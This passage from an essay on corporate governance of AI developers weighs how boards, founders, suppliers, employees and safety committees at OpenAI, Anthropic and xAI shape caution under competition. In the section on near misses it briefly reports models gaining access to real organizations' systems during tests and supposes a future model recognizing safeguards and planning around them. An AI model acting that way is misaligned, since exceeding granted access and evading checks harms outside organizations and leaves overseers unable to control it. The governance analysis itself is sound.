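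Some employees have put safety ahead of money. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) reports that twelve former OpenAI employees told a court that ending the nonprofit's control would create pressure to cut corners. They had already left the company, which made it easier to speak out.

Suppliers have a similar mixture of interests. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and Altman said in 2023 that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it. Zinner reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on November 20, 2026. As a lender, Broadcom would want Anthropic to be careful enough to survive, but as a shareholder and seller of equipment it gains when Anthropic grows faster. None of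 these roles gives it a reason to worry about harm to third parties. The shares that Anthropic issues to such partners mostly carry no votes, but a supplier of scarce equipment can have influence without them.

*Amoral Drift* suggests giving staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But performance is usually measured over three years, and some dangers may take longer to appear. Someone would also have to judge whether the company had met the goals, and according to the chapter, an outside body such as Anthropic's trust would be more reliable than the board. Another idea is to pay staff in cash raised by selling bonds that turn into shares if the company abandons its mission, but few investors would buy enough of them to cover the enormous cost of developing advanced AI.

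### Who would bear the harm

If someone used a model to build a weapon or attack a power grid, most of the victims would have no seat on the developer's board. They would be like the neighbors of a chemical plant, except that they could live anywhere and could not organize beforehand. In this respect, AI developers resemble the firms that did least for outsiders.

The very largest disasters are an exception, because insiders would suffer as well. A disaster on a national scale, like a banking crisis, might cost investors enough through their other shares to make them oppose the risk. But even a shared danger may not stop anyone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on whether its safety methods hold up, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He still works there, and a person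 can reasonably believe that the danger is real and that leaving would not reduce it.

Boards have more reason to prevent harm when the victims can sue. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that had harmed a teenager. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of slides from a Hamburg conference, argues that such verdicts make harm to users one of the risks directors must monitor under their oversight duty.

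The slides also describe a case in which the victims were outsiders. In 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account whose user was planning gun violence. Safety staff urged the company to tell the authorities, but its leaders closed the account instead, because the threat did not meet the company's threshold of "credible and imminent". The user later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and seven lawsuits followed. Lawsuits like these may make companies report more threats, but they will do less to prevent a catastrophe whose damages would exceed what the company could pay.

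### Rivals who go ahead anyway

A chemical company that repairs a leaking tank protects the town beside it, whatever its competitors do. The same is true of AI accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which came from a developer's own tests. Other dangers come from a capability being available at all, and then one company's refusal removes only one source. Suppose that five developers each have a 1% chance of releasing a model that causes a catastrophe:

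All five go ahead: 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

One holds back: 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

The company's restraint removes about a fifth of the danger, or less if a rival hires its engineers or takes over the project. This strengthens the gloomy prediction for the industry as a whole, even if one board is cautious. Thrifts that turned down loans to property developers avoided failure but could not stop other banks from making the loans.

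Fried and Reiter think the fear of losing engineers may also deter OpenAI's guardians from abandoning a project. Anthropic used to pause work on a model that it classed as dangerous, but said in February 2026 that it would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. In November it nevertheless delayed training without waiting for its rivals, so competition limits a company's caution but doesn't rule it out.

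### Founders who keep the votes

Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general vote, which Lichtenberg compares with the arrangements of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Their majority blocks the kind of hostile bid that Hart and Zingales's theory depends on. The evidence on banks is also encouraging, because banks whose managers were hard to remove were less likely to take rescue money in 2008.

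Those managers probably wanted a quiet life, but AI founders do not. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share filing, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic's founders would also gain from a higher share price, even after their pledged gifts. Musk has similar control over xAI, which gave up its public benefit corporation status. According to the Hamburg slides, xAI has published only a draft of its risk rules.

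A founder-controlled company is about as careful as its founders, so it could be much more or much less careful than average. Founder control neither strengthens nor weakens the gloomy rule, but it makes averages from other companies a less reliable guide to how careful the company will be.

### Few accidents to learn from

Food makers, airlines, mines and banks have long histories of failure, from which their directors can learn what to inspect. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so AI developers' directors have to rely on tests and arguments that managers can more easily dismiss. Leo Strine, who wrote the judgment against Blue Bell's board, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) that there is still plenty to learn from society's long experience of companies developing technologies that could do both great good and massive harm.

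AI developers can learn good habits from other industries, such as keeping the people who check a product separate from those who sell it, but that experience is a poor guide to how likely an AI catastrophe is or how much a company should spend to prevent one.

Near misses are starting to make up for the lack of precedent. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained access to real organizations' systems. As at a factory, smaller mishaps can make even a selfish board more careful. But a UN scientific panel warned that stopping the OpenAI incident gives no assurance that people could control more capable systems. Unlike a corroded pipe, a future model might recognize the safeguards and plan around them. The lack of precedent therefore strengthens the gloomy rule a little and reduces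 confidence in every prediction about these companies.

### Can these structures resist commercial pressure?

*GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap* (Ronit Levine-Schnur and Moran Ofir, 2025) argues that companies combining profit with public commitments have the weaknesses of both forms. A summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog calls this "dual incoherence". OpenAI's foundation lacks the independent board and enforceable limits of a traditional charity, while the company faces neither the threat of takeover nor a clear duty to investors. The paper contends that Sam Altman's return after the board fired him showed that the nonprofit's control was an illusion, because directors appointed to serve the public had no money, staff or shareholders to back them.

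Fried and Reiter draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same week. They think the directors had so much power that they almost destroyed the company. The two readings are compatible, because the directors could take the drastic step of dismissing the chief executive but had too little support to make the dismissal last. Holding back a single release requires much less support. OpenAI's safety committee has formally asked for delays twice, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that its role is purely symbolic.

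Roberto Tallarita, who wrote the critique of stakeholder governance with Lucian Bebchuk, expects the profit motive to prevail for other reasons. According to Matteo Gatti's review in Jotwell, Tallarita argues that the people who designed OpenAI's structure had little incentive to make it airtight, because they also needed investors. In his view, Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders by hiring Altman and his team, and a company that truly ruled out profit would raise less money than rivals that were vague about it.

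Events since 2023 have weakened Tallarita's argument about money. Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though they would have almost no influence over the company. But they may have expected that the trust would never cost them much. If so, the argument would still hold for a trust that cost investors a lot.

His last argument, which does not depend on money, is that corporate governance works by giving someone the right to decide when something unforeseen happens, and that right is useless if the AI can no longer be switched off. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports his conclusion that new forms of governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". He favors legal controls like those on nuclear weapons, while companies continue to experiment with boards that have weaker ties to the industry.

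McDonnell and Rozenshtein would rather combine corporate governance with regulation. Regulators might appoint one or two directors. Governments could also reward companies with stronger governance by testing them less often, favoring them for contracts, or allowing only them to develop advanced AI. These rewards would reduce the advantage of less careful rivals, but they would make sense only if the governance structures work, which McDonnell and Rozenshtein admit is not yet known. They also worry that unusual boards will make governments complacent about regulation.

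Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a more practical test. They want each company to name the person who can stop a system and the date that power began. The company should also publish a number outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop. OpenAI's committee comes closest, with a known chair and two formal requests. But OpenAI has not published the details, and the committee's members sit on the foundation's board. Anthropic has promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, but no power to halt anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no developer that had said who outside the company has that power.

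They compare this with bank supervisors, whose pay does not depend on a bank's goodwill and who can freeze its products. Even that may not be enough, since the Swiss regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four researchers also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping the records they recommend.

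### What the evidence predicts

Evidence from other companies gives high confidence that a bare duty to balance interests would change little about how safely an AI developer operates. Stakeholder codes gave victims no remedy, and companies whose chief executives signed the Business Roundtable's pledge did not break the law less often afterwards. The benefit corporation has much the same weakness. According to the Hamburg slides, a company's legal form "confers discretion without directing its exercise", and Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires. Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that owns most of Patagonia, told Latsonas that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely".

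Some doubt remains because nobody has measured whether benefit corporations are safer, and weaker laws seem to have made some firms slightly better borrowers. The prediction would be in serious doubt if a Delaware court overturned a board's decision for neglecting the public, or if directors refused a profitable and legal product against the executives' wishes, with no trust or safety committee pressing them to. Anthropic's training delay is not evidence against it, because the executives chose the delay and an ordinary company's board could have defended the same choice.

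OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions may have somewhat more effect, because attorneys general can enforce it. Fried and Reiter doubt that attorneys general have the staff or political strength to do so.

An explicit safety power, held by independent people who know what is happening, may delay particular releases (moderate confidence). Mines where a union committee could stop dangerous work had far fewer deaths, and OpenAI's committee has already obtained delays. But Boeing's safety committee met often and still was not told clearly enough about the missing records. A delay of a few weeks is much more likely than a permanent refusal, which would set the committee against staff, suppliers and investors at once.

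This prediction would look wrong if the two delays turned out to be routine waits for paperwork, or if OpenAI released a model over the committee's objection. A serious accident after the committee had received a clear warning would be stronger evidence against it. If the warning had never reached the committee, the problem would be the flow of information, and the power to stop a release would still be worth having.

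If a company's guardians and its chief executive fight openly, employees who own shares will probably side with the chief executive. Confidence in this should be low, since it rests on one episode and a plausible motive. Fried and Reiter don't expect such a fight at OpenAI soon, because the new directors were presumably chosen to behave differently, but they think the risk will grow as successors take over. It would count against the prediction about employees if Anthropic's staff used their special vote to support a director whom the trust wanted and the founders opposed, or if staff at either company walked out over an unsafe release.

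As long as several developers remain close to the frontier, a balancing duty or safety committee at one of them is very unlikely to slow the industry, because the others can continue. The forecasters estimate that Anthropic's training delay will barely postpone dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic backed away from its earlier promise to pause once rivals might overtake it.

The most likely way for this prediction to fail is for rivals to match a costly delay without a law requiring it. Something similar happened on a small scale in September 2026, when Altman promised to admit outside evaluators after Amodei had done so, but that step required little sacrifice. The prediction would also fail if one developer were so far ahead that its pause held back the whole field for months. A binding law or treaty would not prove it wrong, because the other companies would no longer be free to continue.
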